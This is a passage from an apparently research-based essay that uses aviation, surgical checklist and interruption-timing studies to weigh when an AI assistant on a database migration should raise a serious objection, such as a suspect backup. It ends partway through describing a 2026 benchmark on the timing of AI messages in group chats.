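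These errors are serious, but the review, like the FAA's earlier sample of incident reports, can't show how often talking causes them. It leaves out crews who chatted and flew normally, and crews who made the same mistakes in silence.

Suppose pilots chat during the descent on 1,000 of 10,000 flights, and 20 of those crews miss an altitude. If 180 of the crews on the other 9,000 flights also miss one, the error rate is 2% with or without conversation, so talking makes no difference. If only 18 do, the rate without conversation is 0.2%. A reviewer who collects only cases of conversation followed by error would have the same 20 reports either way.

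The reports also concern talk that broke the rule, such as chat, sightseeing and unnecessary radio calls. A warning that the aircraft is too low does not break the rule, so it would be in the sample only by mistake.

### Distractions in the operating room

An observer in an operating room can count distractions whether or not anything goes wrong. *A Quantitative Analysis of Intraoperative Distractions and When They Occur* (Raftery, Emmanuel and Ramsay, 2024) covers 20 general operations in Aberdeen. A single observer recorded 1,095 distractions, an average of 54.8 per operation, or about one every four minutes. *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference* (Keogh and Laski, 2021) reports an average of 18.6 per operation across 46 operations at an Irish hospital. Much of the gap arises because the Aberdeen operations were longer. The hourly rates were closer, at 15.6 in Aberdeen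 and 11.1 at the Irish hospital.

The definition of a distraction matters even more. *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks* counted only events that made the anaesthetist stop working and found 1.5 an hour. An earlier study it cites counted anything potentially distracting and found 60.

Researchers also disagree about when distractions cluster. In Aberdeen they came fastest while surgeons were removing tissue or joining the cut ends of the gut, which needs intense concentration. The rate then was 19.2 an hour, and 32.6 in emergency operations. At the Irish hospital, almost three-quarters came in the first and last quarters of the operation. Keogh and Laski also scored each event from 1, for a possible distraction that nobody responds to, to 9, for one that disrupts the whole operation. People coming and going caused the most distractions but averaged only 2.9. Irrelevant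 conversation averaged 3.9. Equipment problems averaged 6.8 and were more common in the middle of the operation. So the number of distractions is a poor guide to when a team is most disturbed.

In 62 heart operations described in *A distractions capture tool for cardiac surgery and lung transplantation*, surgeons were aware of only 21.3% of the recorded distractions. They may have shut out the rest, or they may have been affected without knowing it. Jung, Elfassy and Grantcharov (2020) found in *Factors associated with surgeon's perception of distraction in the operating room* that surgeons felt distracted in 45% of 265 keyhole operations, and that irrelevant conversation made this more likely.

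Whether distractions hurt patients is harder to establish. AHRQ PSNet's *Are operating room distractions, interruptions and disruptions associated with performance* (2021), a summary on a US patient-safety site, covers a review of 27 studies that linked distractions to longer operations, surgical errors, infections and fewer safety checks. But difficult operations take longer and need more equipment, which creates more chances for distraction, and they also go wrong more often. Some of these links would therefore appear even if distractions were harmless.

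Only 80 of the 1,095 distractions in Aberdeen (7.3%) concerned the operation. Raftery and colleagues deliberately left out necessary exchanges unless they held up the work. This makes sense in a study of distraction, but it means their totals can't be used to estimate how much a useful remark disrupts an operation.

### Talk about the patient

Surgical researchers would class an objection about an operation as case-relevant communication, which may have quite different effects from small talk. Tschan, Seelandt and colleagues (2015) studied the two separately in *Impact of case-relevant and case-irrelevant communication within the surgical team*. During 167 open abdominal operations at a Swiss university hospital, psychologists in the operating room coded each exchange involving the surgeons and scrub nurses as relevant or irrelevant to the case. Infection specialists later found that 24 of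 the patients had developed an infection at the surgical site.

The average team had 19.2 relevant exchanges an hour. Each additional exchange was associated with 14% lower odds of an infection deep in the operated area (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.77–0.97). Irrelevant talk during the last 20 minutes, when the surgeons were closing the wound, was associated with higher odds of an infection in the incision (odds ratio 1.29, 1.08–1.55). Before that stage, irrelevant talk was not significantly linked to these infections. Neither were noise, doors opening or side conversations at any time.

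On these figures, what people say matters at least as much as how often they talk, and small talk does the most harm at one particular stage. But there were only 14 deep infections and 10 incision infections, too few for precise estimates. Tschan and colleagues adjusted for risks such as the patient's health and the type of surgery, but a well-run team might both discuss the patient more and operate better. They also counted objections together with instructions, explanations and teaching as relevant talk, so the study can't show that warnings prevented any infections.

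A smaller study came closer to testing whether surgery needs its own quiet period. Wadhera, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *Is the "sterile cockpit" concept applicable to cardiovascular surgery*, measured mental workload during heart operations and found that it rose and fell at different times for people in different roles. A period of silence that suited the surgeon might therefore begin just when the anaesthetist needed to talk. The researchers picked eight critical events during bypass, when a machine does the work of the heart and lungs, and introduced a set form of words for each instead of imposing silence.

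The researchers observed 18 operations before the change and 16 after it. Communication breakdowns fell from 11.5 to 7.3 per operation, while exchanges rose from 35.1 to 46.8, although that increase could have been due to chance (P = 0.06). Breakdowns went from about one for every three exchanges to one for every six. The study had no comparison group, and the staff may have improved for other reasons. Still, the result counts against using surgery as an argument for silence, because the teams apparently communicated better while talking more.

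Other heart teams also talk most when they need to coordinate closely. In *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery*, relevant talk was most frequent when the team was connecting the patient to the bypass machine or disconnecting them from it. Irrelevant talk peaked as the team closed the chest.

People also adjust their small talk to the work without a rule. Widmer, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *More Than Talking About the Weekend*, analysed 1,396 irrelevant conversations in 125 operations. During the main phase of operations that surgeons had rated difficult, the team typically had 1.39 conversations an hour about other work, compared with 2.22 in the easier ones. Widmer and colleagues compare this to a car passenger who talks less in heavy traffic.

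That habit makes the observational studies harder to interpret. If people keep most of their chat for easy moments, it will look less harmful than the same amount of talk would be at random moments. An AI that can't tell how hard the work is would interrupt at some of the moments colleagues avoid.

The suspicious backup falls between relevant and irrelevant. It matters a great deal to the migration, but the engineer doesn't need to know about it to match the next record, and would have to stop thinking about that record to consider it.

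### Surgeons interrupted on purpose

In 2012, Feuerbacher and colleagues ran an experiment with trainee surgeons that tested whether interruptions cause errors. The trainees removed a gallbladder in a virtual-reality simulator, sometimes undisturbed and sometimes with two interruptions and four distractions, including a ringing phone and a dropped metal tray. According to MJA InSight+ (2012), trainees made major errors in 8 of 18 disrupted operations (44%) and in 1 of 18 undisturbed ones (6%).

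The difference is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, but a single message would have a smaller effect. Each trainee faced six events, which Oregon State University acknowledged was a little more often than in real operations. The trainees were also still learning. In another simulator experiment, *Do absorption and realistic distraction influence performance*, 12 medical interns did worse with music, conversation and a poorly handled camera, but that experiment also doesn't show how experienced surgeons would have done.

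The two interruptions in Feuerbacher's experiment were a question about how to treat a previous patient, who was in the recovery room, and a question about why the trainee had chosen this profession. Answering them could not help with the operation, so the experiment measured only the harm an interruption does. A colleague who says "that's the wrong duct" also breaks the surgeon's concentration, but may prevent a major error.

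Even very short interruptions can cause errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an experiment by Altmann and colleagues in which people had to keep their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors just afterwards, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. So even an objection as short as a pilot's callout may make the engineer lose their place in the merge. It would help if the AI waited until they finished the record.

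### Interruptions between tasks

Office experiments have tested the timing of interruptions more directly. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people on-screen jobs that each took about 30 seconds, such as adding numbers, counting words and answering questions about a passage. Now and then a second job of about 20 seconds appeared, either choosing a headline for a news item or deciding whether to trade some shares. It appeared in the middle of the main job for half the participants and between jobs for the other half. Both groups had the same work to do, so any difference should come from the timing.

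Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, studied finer differences in timing. They asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer work and mark where one step ended and the next began. They used the points that most people agreed on to predict the best and worst moments to interrupt. Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web while an experimenter watched their screens and sent them news items. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after someone had finished a correction, and the worst was while they were making it.

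| | Bailey and Konstan | Adamczyk and Bailey |
|---|---|---|
| Moments compared | During a task or between tasks | Predicted best, predicted worst, random, or no interruption |
| Time | 3–27% longer with interruptions during tasks | No significant difference |
| Errors | Twice as many with interruptions during tasks | Not measured |
| Annoyance | 31–106% higher with interruptions during tasks | 56% higher at the worst moment than at the best |

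For a 30-second job, 3–27% is one to eight seconds. Few teams would delay an important message to save that. The doubling of errors is more serious, but how much it matters depends on how many errors people make without interruptions and how much harm each one does.

Adamczyk and Bailey describe the difference in annoyance in their second experiment both as a 56% rise from the best moment to the worst and as a 56% reduction from the worst to the best. These can't both be right, because a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% reduction. Adamczyk and Bailey may also have missed small differences in speed, because their tasks were long and their software recorded events only to the nearest second.

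People felt significantly less rushed when interrupted at the predicted best moment than at a random one, but no other measure improved significantly. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed other benefits. Still, its evidence for avoiding the worst moments is stronger than its evidence for searching for the ideal one.

Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, used software to hold notifications until it detected a breakpoint. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications came immediately. The reaction time presumably excludes how long the notification was held, so people may still have learned the news later.

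*Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) found that people took longer to deal with messages unrelated to their task than with related ones, and longer to get back to work afterwards. It also found that interruptions slowed people most while they were evaluating the results of their work. So the moment when the engineer stops merging may be a worse time to interrupt than it looks, if they are still checking the result.

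Bailey and Konstan cite an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved people's decisions when the workload was low and made them worse when it was high. An engineer who is mostly waiting for a script during the copying phase of the migration might lose nothing by reading about the backup.

### AI assistants for programmers

Research on programming assistants is broadly consistent with the older experiments, and also finds that people care about the number of messages as well as their timing. Kotalwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which an assistant used the state of the code editor to decide when to speak. Programmers were more productive with it than with an assistant that waited for requests, but they preferred it only when its messages were limited in number and spaced out.

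An assistant called Codellaborator offered suggestions after a period of inactivity. Inactivity was a poor signal that a programmer was free, because some participants were still thinking and felt interrupted.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers during five days of normal work. They often dismissed or ignored suggestions that arrived in the middle of a task, for instance just after they declined an edit. The study recommends tying suggestions to clear boundaries, such as a failed build or a test run, and making the assistant less prominent at other times.

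Timing may not explain all of this. Developers who have just declined an AI's edit may be tired of its advice, whereas a failed build gives them a reason to want help. The assistant might get a better response after a failed build even if developers were equally busy at both moments. To test the effect of timing alone, researchers would have to send the same suggestion at different moments, as Bailey and Konstan did with their news items.

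An engineer who ignores a warning about a backup could lose a database, while a developer may lose very little by ignoring a suggested improvement. The field study therefore gives reason to doubt that one message in the middle of a task is enough. If the migration assistant posts at 22:40 and nobody answers, it should raise the matter again at 22:50, when the engineer is more likely to read it.

### When there are too many alerts

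Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after too many needless ones. It is a familiar worry in hospitals, where software warns doctors of drug interactions and allergies. A doctor who overrides such a warning may be right, for example because the patient has taken the same combination safely for years. But overriding can become a habit, and the doctor may then override a warning that matters.

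Experiments lasting an hour or so are badly suited to measuring this harm, because it builds up over weeks and appears only when a real warning comes. It could still be important, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the migration has a 5% chance of producing one serious problem, and overlooking the warning about it would mean a loss of 10,000. If each needless message makes the engineer one percentage point more likely to overlook that warning, each message adds 5 to the expected loss (0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000). Ten messages add 50, nearly as much as the illustrative figure for interrupting the merge.

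Better timing only partly reduces this harm. Participants in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments than at the worst, so good timing may help an AI keep people's attention. But an alarm raised at a breakpoint can still be false. An AI probably protects its serious warnings more by holding back minor messages, or combining them into one, than by sending them all at carefully chosen moments.

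### Minor help and serious objections

In the office experiments, interrupting people at a bad moment slowed them by seconds, doubled their errors and annoyed them more. That is enough reason to hold a suggestion about tidier code until the programmer has finished a function. Waiting a minute or two does almost no harm, and the programmer may be more receptive to the suggestion.

The same effect is small compared with a serious problem. Suppose the engineer makes a slip on one record in 200, and a message doubles that chance for the record they are working on. If each slip took an hour to repair and the team found it before deleting the old database, the interruption would add an expected 18 seconds of work. Suppose also that the AI is 20% sure the backup is bad. If it is bad, waiting for the 23:00 check would delay reopening by five minutes, so waiting would add an expected minute to the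 closure.

On these assumptions, speaking at 22:40 is slightly better than waiting for the check, even in the original schedule. The earlier illustration, by contrast, assumed interrupting did so much harm that the AI should never do it. Speaking at 22:50 is better still, because the merge is over and the team can still reopen on time. But it is better than 22:40 by only those 18 seconds, and that advantage disappears if there is much risk that the AI will fail to speak at 22:50.

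A serious objection may disturb the engineer more than a news item would, because it is worrying and someone has to investigate it, which could take several minutes. Most of that work is necessary no matter when the AI speaks. Timing does affect how hard it is to return to a half-finished task, and the AI can reduce that difficulty by addressing the lead, or by saying that the engineer can finish the current record first. Wadhera and colleagues found that people on the same heart surgery team are busy at different times, so it may be easier to find a free listener than a moment that suits everyone.

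None of the timing experiments tested interruptions that warned people their work was about to fail. The surgical studies of relevant talk are closer to that situation, and they found no sign that teams do better when they keep quiet about the patient. Waiting briefly for a breakpoint before raising a serious objection therefore seems reasonable, as long as nothing irreversible can happen in the meantime.

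## Whether checkpoints bring problems to light

The case for having an AI hold an objection until a checkpoint depends on how reliably checkpoints bring out what people know. In the database migration, the warning about the backup does no good if the lead skips the 23:00 check or rushes through it.

Most of the evidence comes from surgery, where hospitals in many countries adopted the World Health Organization's checklist within a few years of each other. Researchers have compared deaths before and after hospitals introduced it and observed time-outs in the operating room. At one hospital, surgeons gave their own teams false information to see who would object.

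### Eight hospitals and a province

WHO's claim that the checklist sharply reduced complications and deaths is based on a study by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. The eight pilot hospitals ranged from large teaching hospitals in Toronto and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients who had non-heart surgery before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had it after. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

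Much of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer hospitals it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance (P = 0.18). Complications there clearly fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

These are large improvements, but it is hard to tell how much came from people raising concerns. The checklist prompts a conversation and also reminds staff to do things. Haynes and colleagues measured six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. A patient who gets antibiotics on time is less likely to develop an infection whether or not anyone raises a concern. The researchers could not measure how often teams held the briefings that the checklist requires. So the reminders may account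 for most of the improvement, and they don't help with problems that aren't on the list.

Each hospital also had a local investigator leading the project, the backing of its administrators and a visit from the main researchers, who had told it where its safety practices fell short. The study had no comparison group, so any of this could have contributed to the results.

Ontario tried the checklist with less support and on a much larger scale. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked the province's acute-care hospitals when they had adopted a checklist, then compared patient records from before and after. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study covered 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each of two three-month periods. Before the checklist, 0.71% of patients died in hospital or within 30 days. The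 rate afterwards, adjusted for risk, was not significantly different. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), none of the surgical outcomes improved.

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the pilot hospitals. A death rate of 0.71% means about 710 deaths in 100,000 operations. If checklists had prevented a third of them, as large a fall as in the four richer pilot hospitals, nearly 240 fewer patients would have died, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

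One common explanation is that many Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist mainly on paper. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* carries remarks by Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, from an editorial published alongside the study. As the headline suggests, the hospitals probably overstated their compliance. Another explanation is that three months gave staff too little time to change how they worked. In an article published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the study's methods and feared that the study's publication would do patients a disservice. They knew the programme well but also had a stake in its success.

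Ontario's low death rate left less room for improvement than in New Delhi or Manila, but this explains little of the difference in results between Ontario and the richer pilot hospitals, where the death rate started at 0.9%. The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit, because hospitals that join a safety project with enthusiasm may be improving in other ways. Tschan, Keller and colleagues (2021) note in *Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes* that checklists have had their most consistent effects in hospitals that took part voluntarily.

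These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from death rates alone how much each contributed. But Leape's suspicion is easy to check by watching in operating rooms.

### Who turns up, and who listens

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations that observers watched in five UK hospitals. The National Health Service requires the checklist, and hospital audits had shown high compliance. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of the operations. They went through all the information in only 54.9% of those time-outs. The whole team was present for 77.4%, and observers saw active participation in 72.8%.

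Hospitals varied widely around these averages. Teams attempted a time-out in 42% of operations at one hospital and in every operation at another. Active participation ranged from 15% to 93%. Someone with a concern would have had a good chance of being heard at some of these hospitals and a poor chance at others, although all of them officially used the same checklist.

Skipped time-outs are a serious risk for an AI that is saving its objection for one, and 12.6% of these operations had none. In the earlier example with invented figures, the team had a 2% chance of skipping the 23:00 check, so the AI should interrupt the merge if it was more than 28% sure of its concern. If the lead skipped checks as often as these British teams skipped time-outs, that threshold would fall to about 5%. An AI can avoid most of this risk by always raising its objection before the deletion, whether or not the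 check takes place.

A hospital can do much better. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observed 72 time-outs at the University Hospital of Basel, where teams covered almost every item 96–100% of the time. Basel's version ends with a call for objections from the whole team, which isn't in WHO's original, and teams covered that item in 71 of the 72 time-outs. The researchers didn't report whether anyone ever had an objection. Staff also knew they were being watched, and openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of the sessions.

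Teams in the British hospitals attempted the sign out, the pause at the end of an operation, in 8.8% of operations, and Basel's teams carried it out correctly in 7 of 32. When Basel's teams failed, it was usually because someone essential had already left the room or was looking after another patient. An AI should be wary of saving anything for a checkpoint at the end of a job, when people feel they have finished.

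Attendance at a time-out depends partly on when and how someone calls the team together. Korkiakangas analysed video of 20 operations at a British teaching hospital for *Mobilising a team for the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*. More people joined the time-out when it began while most of them were already nearby. How the person starting it addressed the room could also include or exclude colleagues. Anaesthetists and nurses often had other duties at the same time.

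Some time-outs are too short for much discussion. In *The surgical time-out* (2025), Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues report that time-outs for heart surgery at two American hospitals lasted 61 seconds on average. The shortest took 14 seconds, including introductions in teams of six to ten people.

Teams that considered the time-out useful spent longer on it, and their nurses left the room less often during the operation to fetch an instrument that the surgeon turned out to need. Taking the pause seriously might help a team discover missing equipment in time, or a smooth operation may have made the time-out seem more useful, since the researchers asked for opinions afterwards. Once they allowed for differences between surgeons and hospitals, they found no link between the length of the time-out and the nurses' trips.

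### Errors planted on purpose

In *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery* (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020), two senior children's surgeons at a German university hospital deliberately made false statements during real time-outs over 16 months and counted how often a colleague corrected them. This tested whether anyone would notice an error, which observers can't tell just by watching a team read out the patient's name.

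The hospital performed 1,800 operations in that time. The researchers used random lists to choose 120 of them for a deliberate error and to decide what kind of error it would be. For example, the surgeon might give a false name, say left instead of right, or announce a different operation on the same part of the body. The researchers kept the share of operations with an error below one in ten so that nobody would become suspicious. Parents had consented, and a few managers knew, but the residents, anaesthetists, nurses and students in the room did not know.

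The staff were in a good position to catch these errors. When the surgeon called the time-out, everyone was supposed to stop other work and speak up about any discrepancy. In the 120 cases, the teams went through every element of the time-out.

Muensterer and colleagues had expected people to catch more than 90% of the errors. Somebody challenged 65 of the 120, or 54%.

| False statement | Times planted | Times challenged | Share |
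|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Operation | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Only the difference in detection rates between gender and age errors is statistically reliable. The numbers for the other errors are small, and the true detection rate for a wrong operation could be between 20% and 70%. Some of the false ages were probably close enough to the real one to sound right, since the surgeon could misstate the age by up to half. Muensterer and colleagues suggest that people react to obvious discrepancies and let subtle ones pass. They add that a junior person takes little risk by correcting a patient's gender.

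Anaesthetists made 64% of the corrections, nurses 28%, surgical trainees 6% and medical students 1%. The researchers offer several reasons for the anaesthetists' lead. Anaesthetists need a child's age, weight and allergies for their own work, they don't depend on the surgeon for their workflow, and their specialty has a long history of safety training. They also have their own lines to speak in the time-out. The low figures for trainees and students suggest that rank played a part, but they may also have known less about the patient.

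Muensterer and colleagues suspect that errors went unchallenged because of haste, distraction and a feeling that the time-out is one more piece of bureaucracy. They warn that it could become "a routine litany that is passively endured". These are reasonable guesses, but nobody asked the staff afterwards why they had kept quiet. The results therefore don't distinguish someone who wasn't listening from someone who heard the mistake but didn't dare correct the surgeon, and these two problems would need quite different remedies.

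The result is somewhat less damning than it appears, because the count ended before the checkpoint did. The surgeon spoke first, then the anaesthetist, then the nurses, and finally the surgeon asked whether everyone agreed. The ethics board wanted errors corrected promptly, so if nobody had objected by the end of the doctors' part, the surgeon pretended to have just remembered the right information. Some of the 55 missed errors might otherwise have come out when the nurses spoke or when the surgeon asked for agreement. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how readily people interrupt a checkpoint than of how they respond to a direct question.

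It may also help explain why the anaesthetists did so well, since only they and the surgeon had their turn before the count ended.

Nobody "corrected" a true statement in any of the 120 cases, but the teams let almost half the real errors through. An AI with a lower threshold for objecting would probably catch more errors and sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken objection does little harm when everyone has already stopped work.

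### A briefing in the middle of the operation

A time-out can't reveal a problem that appears an hour later. A group of Swiss surgeons and psychologists developed the StOP? briefing, which adds a checkpoint during the operation. The surgeon asks for everyone's attention and tells them the status of the operation, the next objectives and possible problems. The question mark stands for the last step, in which the surgeon asks for questions and observations.

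A surgeon might say, for instance, that the diseased piece of bowel is out, that joining the ends comes next, and that the tissue looks fragile and may bleed. The anaesthetist can then prepare for bleeding, or mention that the patient's blood pressure has been dropping. The exchange typically takes 30 to 90 seconds, according to the University of Bern's *StOP? II Study*.

The surgeon chooses when to hold the briefing, which should be at a breakpoint, such as just before joining the bowel. This avoids interrupting delicate work and leaves the decision to the person who knows best when the work can stop. It also means nobody else can count on the briefing happening at a particular time, although surgeons announce at the end of the time-out when they intend to hold it.

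Tschan and colleagues introduced the briefing in four Swiss surgical departments. They compared nine months of ordinary practice with nine months in which surgeons were supposed to hold at least one StOP? in every operation. The study included 8,256 patients, and 7,745 of them had records complete enough for the main analysis.

| Outcome | Before | With StOP? | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
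|---|---|---|---|
| Infection at the surgical site | 9.8% | 9.6% | 0.98 (0.83–1.15) |
| Death within 30 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.60 (0.39–0.92) |
| Unplanned reoperation | 6.4% | 4.8% | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| Unusually long hospital stay | 21.6% | 19.8% | 0.87 (0.77–0.98) |

Infection hardly changed, and it was the primary outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test. A third fewer deaths would be a remarkable effect for a minute of talk, but deaths were not the main test. The researchers chose infection because, in their earlier observational study, teams that talked more about the case had fewer deep infections. The briefing should have produced more such talk, so its failure to reduce infections noticeably is a reason to put less weight on the earlier link. Tschan and colleagues suggest that infections may depend on what the people at the operating table say to each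 other, whereas StOP? mostly informs those standing further away. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The fall in deaths is based on small numbers, 60 before and 42 after. It is statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients (P = 0.018), but narrowly misses significance without it (P = 0.053). Any other improvement in those hospitals between the two periods would also be credited to the briefing. The researchers knew of no reorganisation or general change in surgical procedures that could explain the results, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out gradual improvements.

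Surgeons also did not always hold the briefing. Nurses documented at least one StOP? briefing in 61.2% of the operations analysed from the second period. The true figure may be higher, because nobody returned a form for a fifth of the operations, and the researchers counted these as having no briefing.

Of the 2,403 patients whose team had a documented briefing, 17 (0.7%) died, compared with 25 (1.6%) of the other 1,523, the same rate as before StOP? was introduced. The difference could mean that the briefing saved lives or that surgeons left it out when patients were in serious trouble. About 77% of the operations with a documented briefing were planned in advance, compared with about 52% of the rest, so the patients without one were much more often emergencies. Tschan and colleagues adjusted for urgency and still found fewer deaths with the briefing, but they couldn't adjust for everything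 that makes a surgeon too busy to hold one. Comparing the whole periods before and after StOP? was introduced is more trustworthy, because it includes every patient whether or not the surgeon held a briefing.

The randomised trial StOP? II should help. It assigns individual surgeons either to learn the briefing or to carry on as usual, with a target of 400 surgeons and 14,000 operations. A copy of its registry entry on Tundra Space's *STOP? II* page gives a completion date of 30 April 2026, but the *STOP? II trial* page of FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, lists the project as running until the end of October. No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

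The trial may not settle the matter even then. Its planners chose a sample size that would probably detect a halving of deaths, from 1.8% to 0.9%, but the first study suggested a smaller effect. If StOP? prevents a third of deaths, the trial has a fair chance of missing the effect, so a result without a significant difference wouldn't show that the briefing is useless.

### One briefing can improve another

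*No signs of check-list fatigue* (Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues, 2023) examined whether adding a second checkpoint made people tired of both. In three of the hospitals that introduced StOP?, observers rated 162 time-outs before the change and 204 after it.

The time-outs improved slightly. Teams covered 97% of the compulsory items, up from 94%, and the observers' average rating for engagement rose from 3.78 to 4.04 on a five-point scale. Time-outs also seemed less rushed and quieter. The improvement came from two of the three hospitals. At the third, which already had high ratings, most measures hardly changed and the social atmosphere became slightly worse.

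Timm-Holzer and colleagues think the new briefing drew people's attention to how they worked as a team. The surgeons had also just been trained individually, and the staff got regular reminders, which alone might have improved the time-outs. The observers knew when StOP? had begun, although they didn't know that the researchers would use their ratings to answer this question. The quality of time-outs differed more between hospitals than it changed at any of them after StOP? began.

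The scores also counted only compulsory items. One hospital required teams to cover all eleven items on its list. The other two had six items each and required only two or three, leaving the surgeon or anaesthetist to bring up the rest if they seemed relevant. A team at those two hospitals could score 100% without discussing blood loss or equipment.

### Whether an invitation lasts

A checkpoint would be more useful if being asked once made people more willing to speak up for the rest of the job. If a surgeon invites a nurse to raise concerns at the time-out, for example, the nurse might then mention a missing sponge an hour later without being asked again.

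Barzallo Salazar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which a surgeon encouraged some trainees to speak up and discouraged others. The encouraged trainees were more willing to challenge a mistake. This is evidence that a senior person's manner affects whether juniors object, and random assignment means the difference isn't due to confident trainees choosing friendlier surgeons. But comparing encouragement with discouragement doesn't show how much encouragement adds to a surgeon's ordinary, neutral behaviour, because some of the difference may come from the discouragement.

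Other, weaker findings support this. Timm-Holzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams that used StOP? found it easier to speak up, and studies in which a tense time-out led to more dismissive communication and worse cooperation later in the operation. A checkpoint that the surgeon runs impatiently could therefore be worse than no checkpoint, because the team learns from it how the surgeon will react if they speak up.

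### What carries over to an AI

An AI has no reason to find its fortieth time-out more tedious than its first, and it can check every statement against the record each time, including an age that is wrong by two years. Many of the errors that Muensterer's colleagues let pass were of this kind. If the lead says at 23:00 that the backup is complete, the migration assistant can check that against the name and size in the log while the others are looking at the clock.

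This works only if the AI has a record that is independent of the mistake. If the surgeon's error had already been in the consent form, an AI that compared the surgeon's words with the form would have found nothing wrong. In the migration, an assistant that reads only the script's final message, "backup finished", would agree with the lead.

An AI depends on people to include it in a checkpoint, and people still get tired of rituals. The British observers found somebody missing from more than a fifth of the time-outs. An AI may be left out simply because the lead holds the 23:00 check by phone when the assistant can read only the channel. To include it, the lead would have to post a message opening the check and wait for the assistant's reply before the deletion.

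The planted errors offer some support for giving the AI its own turn early in the check, with a question it must answer. The anaesthetists had such a turn and made most of the corrections, but they also had other advantages, so this evidence is only suggestive. A general "any objections?" at the end is still better than nothing, but by then the lead has announced the plan and everyone is ready to start.

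An invitation may change an AI's behaviour too, by giving it permission rather than courage. The AI may need permission because a developer or team has told it to stay out of conversations unless asked, or to post only what is essential. The lead can give that permission at the start of the evening by saying that the AI may raise doubts about the backup at any time. The surgical experiments can't show how long a model would keep acting on this, or whether a later "please keep the channel clear" would cancel it, but a team can test both.

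In StOP?, the person in charge does most of the talking, and the migration could also work this way. At 22:50, when the merge is over, the engineer could post that the records are merged, that deletion follows the 23:00 check, and that 14 postcodes still look wrong, and then ask whether anyone has seen anything else. This would invite the assistant to speak ten minutes before the formal check, and it might also learn things that it can't find in the logs, such as whether the backup is compressed.

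Because the surgeon does most of the talking, we can't tell from the Swiss results how much the question at the end helped. The benefit, if real, may have come from anaesthetists and nurses knowing what the surgeon would do next rather than from anyone objecting to it.

A team could also use Muensterer's method to test its own checkpoint. In a rehearsal, the lead could announce the wrong database name and see whether the assistant objects, and then whether anyone acts on the objection. Whether anyone acts needs a separate test, because Muensterer and colleagues counted an error as caught as soon as someone spoke, and the surgeon, who had planted it, already knew the objection was right. A lead who believes the backup is good and has customers waiting may hear the same objection and carry on.

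## Whether an AI can judge the right moment

An AI that saves its objections for a checkpoint lets the team choose the moment, but one that uses an urgency threshold or waits for a breakpoint has to choose the moment itself, without knowing what will happen next. Several 2026 studies measured how well current models do this. The most detailed one is about useful facts in group chats, and most of the others are about guiding people who are cooking or assembling something.

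### Placing a message in a group chat

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, isolated timing by giving models a finished message and asking when to post it. Their benchmark, PITCH, comes from real text chats among 89 people, many of them from universities. Participants chatted in 35 groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes. Twenty-one groups discussed a research question, and 14 planned a trip or an event. The median conversation had 52 messages.

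Afterwards, the participants reread their transcript and used a search tool and an AI drafting tool to write messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. One message recommended cheap seafood restaurants in Boston, and another explained how often trains run from there to New York. They wrote 384 messages, with a median length of 67 words. The median for an ordinary turn was ten, so most of the messages would have stood out in the chat.

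For each message, members of the group then marked the ideal turn to post it after and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said that it shouldn't appear at all. They did this alone at first, then saw the others' answers and could change their own. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments rejected a message outright, so almost every message was welcome at some point, and the difficulty was finding that point. A transcript alone can't show when people would have welcomed something that nobody said.

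Wang and colleagues removed phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed the right place. They then tested 15 models in three set-ups, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the live set-up, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message, and its first yes was final. In the delayed set-up, it could insert the message after any of the last few turns, which gave it up to five turns of hindsight. In the full-transcript set-up, it read the whole conversation and picked one turn.

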